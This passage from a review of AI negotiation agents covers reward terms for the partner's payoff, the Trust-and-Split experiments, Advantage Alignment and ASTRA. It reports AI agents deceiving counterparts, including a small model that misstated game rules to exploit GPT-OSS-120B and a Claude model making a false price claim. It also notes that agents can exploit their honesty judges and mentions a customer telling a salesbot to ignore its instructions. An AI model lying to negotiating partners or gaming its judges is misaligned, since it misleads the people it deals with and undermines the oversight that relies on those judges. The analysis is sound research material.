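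The penalty must also outweigh the reward gained from the lie. In the cologne example, the bluff lowered the price from the seller's last request of $35 to $30, which was worth about 0.15 in reward. A penalty of 0.15 would cancel that gain if the judge caught every lie, but the penalty would have to be about 0.61 if the judge caught one in four. The agent might also learn to tell the lies that the judge tends to miss, as models in other tasks have learned to exploit their judges.

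A marketplace could instead leave the agent's reward alone and penalize dishonest sellers through their reputation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies this approach. It argues that most earlier work either diagnoses dishonesty or changes the model, while a marketplace operator usually controls only the incentives on its platform. A reputation penalty could give even an own-utility agent a reason to be honest, if a bad reputation reduces its later profits. In the one-off bargains that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied, agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a lie never hurt them in later deals. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues found that models with better reputations tended to take smaller shares of the gain, so the later profits would have to make up for what an agent gives up in each deal by being honest.

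## Partners who exploit an agent that values their payoff

A partner term can discourage an agent from lying, but it doesn't stop the partner from lying to the agent. It can even increase what the partner gains by lying, because the agent gives things up for a partner who claims to want them.

### Claiming 10 for every item

Suppose Alice's reward is joint welfare and she believes what Bob tells her. They are again dividing 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. Bob's true values are 0 for a book, 7 for the hat and 1 for a ball, but he claims that every object is worth 10 to him. No object is worth more than 2 to Alice, so she gives him all six and expects a joint total of 60. Alice actually gets 0 points and Bob gets 10, although a total of 15 was possible. If Bob had been honest, Alice would have received 8 points and Bob 7, so Bob gains 3 points from the lie and Alice loses 8.

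If a program calculates the reward from true values, Alice earns 10 instead of 15 for believing him. Training could therefore teach her to doubt such claims, but only if she meets liars during training. Two joint-welfare agents that learn together have no reason to lie to each other, so neither encounters lies.

In Deal or No Deal, Alice would again be able to detect the lie because the values must add up to 10. If she rejects any claim that doesn't, and all values are whole numbers, no lie is sure to get Bob more than the truth would. To win the hat and all the balls, he would have to claim at least 3 for the hat and 3 for each ball, which adds up to at least 12. Most buyers and sellers have no fixed total to check claims against.

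A smaller partner weight β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.25 an honest Bob gets nothing, since 0.25 × 7 is less than the 2 points Alice gets from the hat. A Bob who claims 10 for everything still gets everything, since 0.25 × 10 is 2.5. If nothing limits his claims, he can offset any cut in β by claiming more.

With a fairness term, Bob does better by understating what he has won. Suppose Alice has the Fehr–Schmidt reward with a = b = 0.75, and Bob claims that the hat is worth 4 to him and each ball 2. The 8–7 deal now looks like 8–4 to Alice, which gives her a reward of 5. She can raise her reward to 6 by giving Bob a ball, which makes the deal look like 6–6, so she does. The true result is 6–8, so Bob has gained a point and Alice has lost two. This time the values he claims add up to 10.

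### Accepting nothing

Bob can also get everything without lying by refusing to sign unless he gets the whole pool. A joint-welfare Alice gives in because her reward is 10 if she signs and 0 if she walks away. She would make the same choice with any β above zero. The prosocial networks of Cao and colleagues also gave in to selfish partners.

Alice might even give up a good alternative. If she could get 6 points without a deal and Bob could get nothing, joint welfare is 10 if she signs and 6 if she leaves, so she signs and loses 6 points. A smaller weight does help here. At β = 0.5, her reward is 5 for signing and 6 for leaving, so she leaves.

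Better information would protect Alice from Bob's false claims but not from his ultimatum. To resist the ultimatum, she needs a reason to refuse it or a way to make Bob worse off later for being greedy.

### Trust-and-Split

The fullest language-model test of these problems is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues, November 2025, since revised). In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds.

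At the start of a round, each player privately gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the two requests add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players see the hands and requests before the next round.

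The table shows three possible rounds.

| Losing hand asks for | Winning hand asks for | Losing hand's points | Winning hand's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Because the hands change from round to round, two players who always leave the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two players who always ask for everything.

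In a single round, a player who asks for more coins gets more, whatever the other player asks for. Greed is therefore the best choice in any one round, although both players would be better off if neither were greedy. Researchers call this kind of game a social dilemma. The players cannot walk away, so a player can punish greed only by being greedy in later rounds.

### Training on own points and on the sum

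Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to maximize their own points in games against themselves. The three games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and a version of Trust-and-Split without messages in which both players know all the values. They removed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and labeled its two actions A and B so that the models couldn't recall the standard strategy.

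Every model became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out more cooperative but stopped cooperating. In the game without messages, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split told each other their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins. An honesty judge like those used in earlier studies would probably have rated them highly.

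The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' points. The table compares the average points per round of these cooperative agents and the greedy ones in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |

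The cooperative agents earned almost the maximum with one another, but with greedy partners they earned 17.5 points, 10 less than a greedy agent would have earned in their place. This is strong evidence that greedy partners can exploit them, since the result varied little between runs (standard deviation 1.4).

With a cooperative partner, the greedy agent earned only 0.7 points more than a cooperative agent did. The partner lost 32.4 points, so almost none of its loss went to the greedy agent.

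If a cooperative agent had asked for all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand, it would have averaged 25 points against a greedy partner. It averaged 17.5, so it must sometimes have asked for fewer coins even when it valued them more. The greedy agent's messages may have persuaded it to, or it may have backed down after earlier rounds.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had found the same pattern in small networks. They adapted the game with peppers and cherries so that both sides knew all the values and made demands at the same time. Agents trained on the summed reward did well with each other but lost to selfish agents, because they kept cooperating and never learned to retaliate.

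### Misstating the rules to a larger model

A training partner can be exploitable even when its reward has no partner term. Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own points as the reward, to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen partner, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their scores kept widening.

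The small model exploited its partner partly by misstating the rules. In one example, it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock. It told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, so the small model valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although its own instructions contained the true rules. The researchers observed that GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner might be deceiving it.

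This lie lowers the players' combined score. If both would otherwise ask for all ten coins, a player with the losing hand who persuades its partner to give them all up gains 5 points, while the partner loses 50. If the small model's reward gave the partner's payoff a weight above 0.1, the lie would no longer increase that reward.

The researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, and it might have noticed the lie with more reasoning. They found similar exploitation of GPT-5 nano, also with low reasoning effort, but ran that experiment only once because of its cost.

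General-purpose models may be easy to exploit because their training makes them agreeable. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* cites a 2025 study by Nicoló Fontana and colleagues, which found that earlier language models were unusually forgiving in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and less likely than people to retaliate. Also rewarding such a model for its partner's payoff could make it even easier to exploit.

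### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues tested a remedy meant to produce a reciprocal agent, which cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops when they do not. The remedy adapts Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues developed for small networks.

An agent's advantage in a round measures how much better it did than usual. To estimate this for language models, the researchers play a group of games with the same sequence of hands. The advantage in round t is the agent's points from that round to the end of the game, with later points counting slightly less, minus the average for the other games in the group.

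Ordinary training on own points makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's advantage, A_t. Advantage Alignment uses a different credit:

C_t = A_t + ηγB_t × (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

B_t is the partner's advantage in the same round. The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight. The designer chooses η, the strength of the added term. (The papers call it β, but it is not the partner weight β used earlier.)

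The credit is the agent's own advantage plus the partner's advantage multiplied by how well the agent has done so far. The multiplier works like a partner weight that is positive if earlier rounds went well for the agent, negative if they went badly, and zero in the first round.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and η = 1, and the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were 0.4 and 0.2. The weight on the partner in round three is 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.4), or about 0.45. The table shows the credit for a generous move, which takes 0.1 from the agent and gives the partner 0.5, and for a greedy move, which gives the agent 0.1 and takes 0.5 from the partner.

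| Earlier rounds | Weight on the partner | Credit for the generous move | Credit for the greedy move |
|---|---|---|---|
| went well (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| went badly (−0.4, −0.2) | −0.45 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| none yet | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Duque and colleagues derive the formula from two assumptions: the partner tries to maximize its own points, and it chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. The argument then runs as follows:

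1. The agent wants its partner to repeat actions that were good for the agent.
2. The partner will repeat them if they lead to better results for the partner.
3. The agent should therefore help the partner after the partner has done something good for it, and hurt the partner after the partner has done something bad.

The agent still cares only about its own points. It helps its partner because this makes cooperating worthwhile for the partner. An agent that always cooperates rewards its partner for greed as well as cooperation, so the partner has no reason to cooperate.

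In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the small networks and the language models learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. The added term is zero in the first round, but the agent can still benefit from cooperating then, because its first-round advantage includes the points from all later rounds. Defecting first would lower that advantage if the partner retaliated.

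### Results with three kinds of partner

Piche and colleagues trained eight reciprocal agents for each game, using Qwen-2.5-7B, and paired them with copies of themselves, cooperative agents and greedy agents. These are the results for Trust-and-Split:

| Partner of the reciprocal agent | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| a copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
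| greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The reciprocal agents earned 8.7 more points against greedy partners than the cooperative agents did, and they held the greedy partners to 30.0 points instead of 50.6. But they earned 8.3 fewer points with their own kind than the cooperative agents did with theirs. If all the non-greedy partners were of the agent's own kind, reciprocal agents would therefore earn more on average only if about half or more of all partners were greedy.

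That comparison includes two runs in which training failed and the agents became greedy. Those two earned about 27.5 with copies of themselves, so the other six must have averaged about 46. If we count only the successful agents, the break-even share of greedy partners falls to roughly 30%.

The two failed runs may also explain why the reciprocal agents seem to exploit cooperative partners, scoring 44.9 to the partners' 37.1. If the failed agents treated cooperative partners as other greedy agents did, they would account for the whole gap. In the game without messages, the gap was larger (134 to 102.7), and by the same estimate, failed agents account for a little over half of it. Some successful agents there probably took extra points from partners who never retaliated. The method allows this, since a partner who cooperates regardless gives the agent no reason to be generous.

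In the game without messages, the reciprocal agents earned 82.0 against greedy partners, who earned 86.5. An agent programmed to always cooperate earned 68.3, while its partners earned 141.7.

The researchers also tested the reciprocal agents against partners that could adapt. They froze the reciprocal agents and trained new agents against them, rewarding the new agents for their own points, as they had against GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents didn't find a way to exploit the reciprocal ones and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned them more. This is better evidence of protection than the results against fixed greedy partners, though agents trained another way might still find a weakness. The researchers don't claim a worst-case guarantee.

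Instructions alone did not produce the same behavior. Untrained models told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they didn't cooperate reliably in the two games about dividing items.

### Where the method failed

In Trust-and-Split and in the game without messages, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues trace these failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to write its messages and the probabilities the training program used to learn from those messages. The failed agents' language drifted, and they often stopped following the required format.

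The researchers trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, and all three runs broke down. After about 400 steps, the model's outputs became much more random and then malformed. The researchers had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so training might work with different ones, but so far all the successes with language models have come from Qwen-2.5.

Agents become greedy if the strength setting η is too small, but if it is too large, they can raise their credit by doing badly themselves. Once an agent's earlier advantages are negative, hurting the partner earns positive credit, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers used the smallest strength that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

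The training program needs to know the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't. These rewards are easy to get in a simulation but hard to get with real customers. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation and resist exploitation. It covers only two-player games, where the agent always knows whom to punish.

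For more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) multiplies every partner's advantage by the same sum of the agent's past advantages. If one greedy partner makes that sum negative, the weight becomes negative for all the partners, including those who cooperated.

An agent can influence how its partner learns without benefiting the partner. Piche and colleagues describe *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* as showing that language-model agents can steer others into patterns of play that are easy to exploit.

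Trust-and-Split also makes reciprocity easier than most bargaining does. Both players see the hands after each round, so they discover any lie before the next message. A car buyer rarely learns the lowest price the seller would have accepted, so a reciprocal agent in that position could respond to a tough price but not to a successful bluff.

### ASTRA's changing weight

An agent can also make its concern for the partner conditional while it bargains, without any training. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built such an agent from GPT-4o for the campsite game CaSiNo. Before each offer, the agent judges how its partner is behaving, and a program searches for the divisions that maximize

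S_a + (1 − λ)S_p

where S_a is the agent's score and S_p is its estimate of the partner's score. The program also limits S_a to a maximum that the agent sets for that turn. GPT-4o chooses λ, which runs from 0 to 1.

The weight on the partner's score is therefore 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the agent ignores the partner's score, and at λ = 0 it maximizes joint welfare. Kwon, Hae and colleagues write that a λ near 0 favors the partner's utility, but at 0 the agent weighs both scores equally.

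The agent classifies a partner as generous if its latest offer asks for less than the one before, neutral if it asks for the same, and greedy if it asks for more. The table gives the average λ the agent chose. The last column applies the resulting weight to Alice's negotiation with an honest Bob.

| Partner's latest move | λ | Weight on the partner | Alice's best deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| generous | about 0.3 | about 0.7 | 8–7 |
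| neutral | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 8–7 |
| greedy | about 0.9 | about 0.1 | 10–0 |

A greedy Bob would lose his claim to the hat, but a Bob who demands everything in his first offer and never changes it would count as neutral. A separate check counts an offer as fair if the two scores are within 4 points of each other or the partner asks for no more than half of the maximum score. The agent also walks away if the partner makes no concession for three turns in a row or, after a warning, twice offers less than the agent could get without a deal.

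λ has less control over the final offer than the formula suggests. To allow for errors in its estimates, the program also tries values up to 0.3 above and below the one GPT-4o chose, so the lists of possible offers for greedy and neutral partners overlap. The agent then picks from the list by estimating how likely the partner is to accept each offer and how well it fits a bargaining tactic.

The agent estimates its partner's score partly from what the partner says it wants. It checks these statements against the partner's offers, which should catch a partner who says it cares most about food but then asks for firewood. A more careful liar could call firewood its top priority, ask for all of it, and then give some up. The agent would count this as generous even if the partner never needed firewood. The 2017 agents' trick of conceding worthless items would work the same way.

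### What the planner earned

Kwon, Hae and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations in each condition, with GPT-4o as the partner. The maximum score is 36, and the averages imply that each side got 5 points when either walked away.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the planner | no set personality | 20.12 | 16.36 | 4% |
| with the planner | no set personality | 21.22 | 12.98 | 16% |
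| with the planner | told to be greedy | 7.90 | 6.68 | 85% |
| with the planner | told to be fair | 18.16 | 10.80 | 35% |

With ordinary partners, the planner raised the agent's payoff by about one point and lowered the partner's by more than three, so joint welfare fell. This is partly because the agent was instructed to open with an aggressive offer, usually worth about 30 points, and then concede gradually.

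The agent conceded an average of 2.3 points when its partner made a generous move and almost nothing to greedy or neutral partners. This limits how much a stubborn partner can win, but it also penalizes a partner who starts with a fair offer and stands by it. Kwon, Hae and colleagues report that the fair partners stuck rigidly to what they considered a fair deal, and that over a third of those negotiations failed.

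With greedy partners, the agent averaged 7.9 points, only 2.9 more than it would have earned by never making a deal. If it would have averaged more than 7.9 by giving in, its firmness lowered its score. A principal who expects to meet the same partner again might still accept that loss, since giving in teaches the partner to be greedy next time.

Six experts rated the planner's offers as more strategic than the partner model's, 2.91 versus 1.98 on a four-point scale. The experts read transcripts, so their ratings don't show how the agent would do against people who tried to exploit it.

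### A limit on how much the agent gives up

A fixed minimum is simpler than a changing weight. Suppose Alice maximizes joint welfare but never signs a deal worth less than 6 points to her. With an honest Bob, she still reaches 8–7. If Bob claims 10 for every object, she still gets at least 6 points. The best deal for Bob under that limit is 6–8, so lying gains him at most one point over the honest deal. His ultimatum also fails, because she won't sign a deal that gives her nothing.

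The minimum protects her because it depends only on her own values, which Bob can't misrepresent. The a-term in the Fehr–Schmidt reward relies instead on a guess at what the partner gets.

The minimum is hard to choose. If Alice's were 9, she and Bob could never reach 8–7, and a partner unwilling to accept a poor deal would refuse the deals she still allowed. The threshold in *The Art of Saying No* had a milder version of this effect. Setting the minimum at the agent's reservation value avoids this problem, but in Deal or No Deal that value is zero, so Bob could take everything.

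A designer can put the minimum in the reward or in a separate program that blocks any deal below it. The reward only makes such deals less likely, while the program stops them even when a partner has persuaded the agent to accept one.

### A single encounter

Reciprocity gives little protection to an agent that will never meet its partner again. A tit-for-tat player loses the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma to a greedy partner, 0 to 5. Over ten rounds, it retaliates and averages 0.9 points per round to its partner's 1.4. If they play only once, it gets nothing and has no chance to retaliate.

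Advantage Alignment has the same limit. With only one round, there are no earlier advantages to add up, so the extra term is zero and the method becomes ordinary training on the agent's own points. In one round of Trust-and-Split, that means the agent learns to ask for every coin.

ASTRA can react within a single negotiation because the two sides exchange several offers, each of which gives it evidence. This works against a partner who grows greedier over time, but less well against one who lies consistently from the first message.

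In a one-off deal, an agent with a partner term therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on future interactions. It can refuse deals below its minimum, ignore claims it can't check, and compare the partner's statements with facts it already has, such as the rules that GPT-OSS-120B failed to consult.

Alice can do still better by offering Bob a choice of the hat, one ball or both books, and keeping the rest. Each option leaves her with 8 points. Bob would get 7 points from the hat, 1 from the ball and nothing from the books, so he picks the hat, and they reach the 8–7 deal without Alice having to believe what he says about his values. Bob can still turn down all three and demand more, so she also has to be willing to leave without a deal.

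## Whether an agent acting for someone should value the other side's payoff

So far, Alice has bargained as if the points were hers. When an agent acts for a principal, the payoff belongs to the principal, so a designer who adds a partner term to the agent's reward needs a reason the principal could accept.

### Loyalty to the principal

The simplest objection to a partner term is that it makes the agent give up some of the principal's payoff to benefit the other side. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, starts from the legal duties of human representatives. It cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of that law, under which an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, and deal candidly and diligently.

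Small concessions add up when an agent makes many deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, points out that firms could use agents to negotiate with suppliers they can't afford to deal with individually, so systematic errors would recur across all those contracts. An agent that gave away $50 unnecessarily on each of 10,000 contracts would cost the firm $500,000. A joint-welfare reward would show no loss, because the suppliers would have gained the same amount. The study instead separates the value an agent creates from the value it transfers to the other side or destroys.

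A partner term can also weaken an agent's incentive to protect private information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as control over information and notes that a reply can be honest and useful to the other side but still harm the principal. If the cologne buyer reveals its $56 budget, the price may rise, but joint welfare stays the same as long as the deal closes. With β = 1, the reward therefore doesn't discourage the buyer from revealing its budget.

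But principals don't always want the most money. Someone selling a bicycle to a neighbor may want a fair price, and four of the ten users in Kwon and colleagues' study chose styles such as polite or considerate. Loyalty is therefore a strong argument against developers giving weight to the partner's payoff without asking the principal, but a weak one if the principal chose that weight.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* shows how an agent could leave such choices to its principal. Its agents have two thresholds, one for deals they may accept alone and one for deals they must ask about. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens these thresholds partway through. An agent could also ask its principal before making a concession to a neighbor, but a β fixed in training can't change with the principal's wishes.

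### Concern that pays for itself

On the instrumental view, an agent that gives some weight to the partner's payoff earns more for its principal, because fewer partners walk away, the combined payoff is larger, and partners come back for repeat business. Tests with people by Sunder and colleagues and by Chawla and colleagues give this view some support. Agents rewarded partly for the partner's payoff earned about as much for themselves as selfish agents did, and their human partners earned more than they did with selfish agents.

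However, an own-utility reward already counts the points an agent loses when a partner walks away. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, people scored the most points against an agent that had been trained with a selfish reward and a partner that held out.

The value of repeat business is harder to learn because most training rewards cover a single deal. Suppose the rice seller, who can get $1.00 elsewhere, charges $1.90 and each buyer has a 20% chance of returning after every purchase. The seller averages 1.25 sales per buyer, for a profit of about $1.13. If the seller charges $1.50 and the chance of returning is 90%, it averages ten sales per buyer, for a profit of $5.00.

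An own-utility reward for a single sale is higher at $1.90 than at $1.50, and a partner weight β below 1 doesn't change this. At β = 0.5, the reward is 0.95 at $1.90 and 0.75 at $1.50. A fairness term with b above 0.5 would make the reward higher at $1.50, but even for a tourist who will never return. Rewarding the seller's profit over the whole relationship solves the problem directly.

Even then, the agent may not learn to cooperate. Piche and colleagues found this when they trained agents on their own points over ten rounds of Trust-and-Split. Advantage Alignment, which adds a changing weight on the partner's results, led to cooperation in most runs.

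This is the best evidence for the instrumental view, and it supports using the partner's payoff as a training aid. The principal's payoff is still the goal, so the test of such a term is how many points the agent earns for the principal against partners it did not train with.

### Choosing a representative with a different goal

Economists have a separate argument, called strategic delegation, for giving an agent a goal other than its principal's. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling gave the example of a driver whose insurance company handles a claim. The company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver could, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

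*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies the idea to competing firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. When firms compete on quantity, an owner can gain by rewarding sales as well as profit, because a rival that knows the manager will produce a lot cuts its own output. If both owners do this, both firms produce more and earn less than if they had rewarded profit alone. When firms compete on price, owners instead want managers who sell less at higher prices, since a rival may respond by raising its own prices.

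The same idea applies to a simple bargain. Suppose the buyer's agent is rewarded only for the buyer's gain, the seller's agent is rewarded for the seller's gain plus β times the buyer's, and both agents know this. They divide the $1.00 gain from the rice by settling on the price that maximizes the product of their rewards, the Nash product used earlier.

| Seller's agent's β | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
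|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.25 | $1.33 | $0.33 | $0.67 |
| 0 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| −0.5 | $1.67 | $0.67 | $0.33 |

A seller does worse when its agent visibly cares about the buyer, because the agent has more to lose from a failed deal, so the buyer can push harder. The seller does better if the agent visibly dislikes the buyer's gains. In this kind of bargain, strategic delegation is therefore an argument for a negative partner term.

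The advantage disappears when the buyer's principal does the same. If both agents have β = −0.5, the price returns to $1.50, but each agent now refuses any deal that gives it less than a third of the gain. Both principals would face a greater risk of the negotiation ending without a deal, for no benefit.

Visible objectives can also make cooperation possible. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when everyone knows the representatives' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. Suppose Alice's principal publicly rewards her only if she gets at least 8 points, and Bob's rewards him only if he gets at least 7. Of the 24 ways to split the 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls, only the 8–7 deal satisfies both. With targets of 6 and 8, only the 6–8 deal does. The principals still have to settle on a pair of targets, and if both insist on 8, no deal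 satisfies both.

### When the other side can't see the objective

The table assumes that the buyer knows β. Suppose the seller secretly sets it to −0.5, and the buyer, expecting an ordinary agent, makes a final offer of $1.20. Accepting would give the seller's agent a reward of 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.20, so it refuses, and the seller misses a 20-cent gain that an agent with an own-utility reward would have accepted.

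The seller can't solve this by having the agent say it is tough, because any agent can say that. Such claims can be false, as the cologne buyer's "I can go no higher" was. A hidden objective can still help if buyers already expect tough sellers and make higher offers, but the seller then depends on a reputation that others created.

Hiding a positive weight doesn't make it safe either, because a buyer who bargains with the same agent repeatedly could discover how low it will go. With β = 0.25, the agent would accept as little as $0.67, a loss of 33 cents, because a quarter of the buyer's $1.33 gain offsets that loss in its reward.

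*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, finds that delegating to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment because the people who delegate can't change course partway through or react emotionally to what others do. But the commitment influences the other side only if the other side knows what the agent will do. A principal could publish its agent's minimum price, or a marketplace could enforce it. The review also notes that delegation can lead to more selfish behavior and even cheating.

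### Honesty without a share of the reward

On the constraint view, an agent owes the other side honesty and consideration, but its objective should include only its principal's payoff. The bread seller may ask for $2.30, keep its limit private, and walk away, but it may not claim that $2.30 is the lowest price it can accept when it could get only $1.32 elsewhere.

A constraint against deception is stricter than a penalty, because it rules out lying however much the agent would gain. But training can only approximate a constraint, because the training program has to detect the lies.

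Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, comes close to this view. It distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests also matter. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests". Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals.

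It is less clear what consideration for the other side requires. The trained cologne buyer took most of the gain from deals with sellers who begged for a better price, and an agent could do that without lying. A rule against false statements would not prevent this, but a fairness term in the reward might.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar default, that the assistant "should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties". A developer or user can explicitly override this default, so a principal could tell its agent to bluff. However, OpenAI warns that misleading others may violate its usage policies. Anthropic generally ranks ethical behavior, including honesty, above helpfulness to the companies and people using Claude.

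OpenAI also counts some withholding of information as lying, depending on how it affects the user's understanding. An agent that keeps its user's price limit from a seller therefore probably doesn't break the rule. Another rule prohibits the assistant from pursuing goals that don't follow from its instructions. This rule is hard to reconcile with a partner weight that a developer trains in for its own sake, but easier if the weight serves the user's goals.

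These passages are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and the main changes it listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not concern third parties.

The other side of a bargain is sometimes the agent's user rather than a third party. When a company puts a sales chatbot on its website, the customer haggling with it is usually the user. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells a car salesbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, which the bot should refuse. The company's instructions take priority, but the assistant is still supposed to help the customer. Under Anthropic's definitions, this customer would also be one of Claude's principals, with some protections that the company can't remove. Loyalty to "the principal" doesn't settle what such an agent should do, because it has two.

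These documents describe what the companies intend, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always comply. For example, the seller that made the false claim in the bread negotiation was Claude Opus 4.7.

### Markets where most negotiators are agents

The social view covers all the deals in a market together. If most negotiators are agents, a person whose agent gives up a point to a partner who values it more will benefit when agents do the same for them in other deals. Wasted value and abandoned negotiations hurt everyone, so people could be better off if every agent's reward included its partner's payoff.

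The results from Trust-and-Split show why principals might not choose cooperative agents on their own. A greedy agent earned more than a cooperative one against both kinds of partner, so each principal does better with a greedy agent whatever the others choose. Yet everyone would earn far more if all chose cooperative agents than if all chose greedy ones.

A developer whose models represented people on both sides of many deals could change this. Anthropic's document already mentions Claude negotiating with an agent that may be another instance of Claude. The developer could give all its agents the same reward term for the partner's payoff, but competitors' selfish agents could then exploit them unless the term depended on how the partner behaved.

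OpenAI rejects giving its models a social goal of this kind. Its *Model Spec* tells the assistant not to act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed to. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Adding a partner term is a narrower choice, but the developer would still be deciding how much of a user's money to give up to benefit someone else.

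Joint welfare also leaves out everyone who isn't part of the negotiation. Suppose the agents of two rice sellers negotiate over which towns each will serve. With a joint-welfare reward, the agents may give each seller a monopoly in its own towns, because that maximizes the sellers' combined profit, even though buyers pay more. A reward that helps a buyer and a seller trade could therefore help competitors collude.

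There is little evidence on how AI changes negotiations with more than two sides. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that there is little experimental data on settings where one participant's AI-assisted action changes what the others can earn. The paper distinguishes AI that proposes moves for a person to approve, AI that critiques the person's own proposals, and AI that decides alone. In the first two cases, the person can reject a concession that the AI suggested because its reward includes the other side's payoff. When the AI decides alone, the person may not find out about the concession until the AI has agreed to it.
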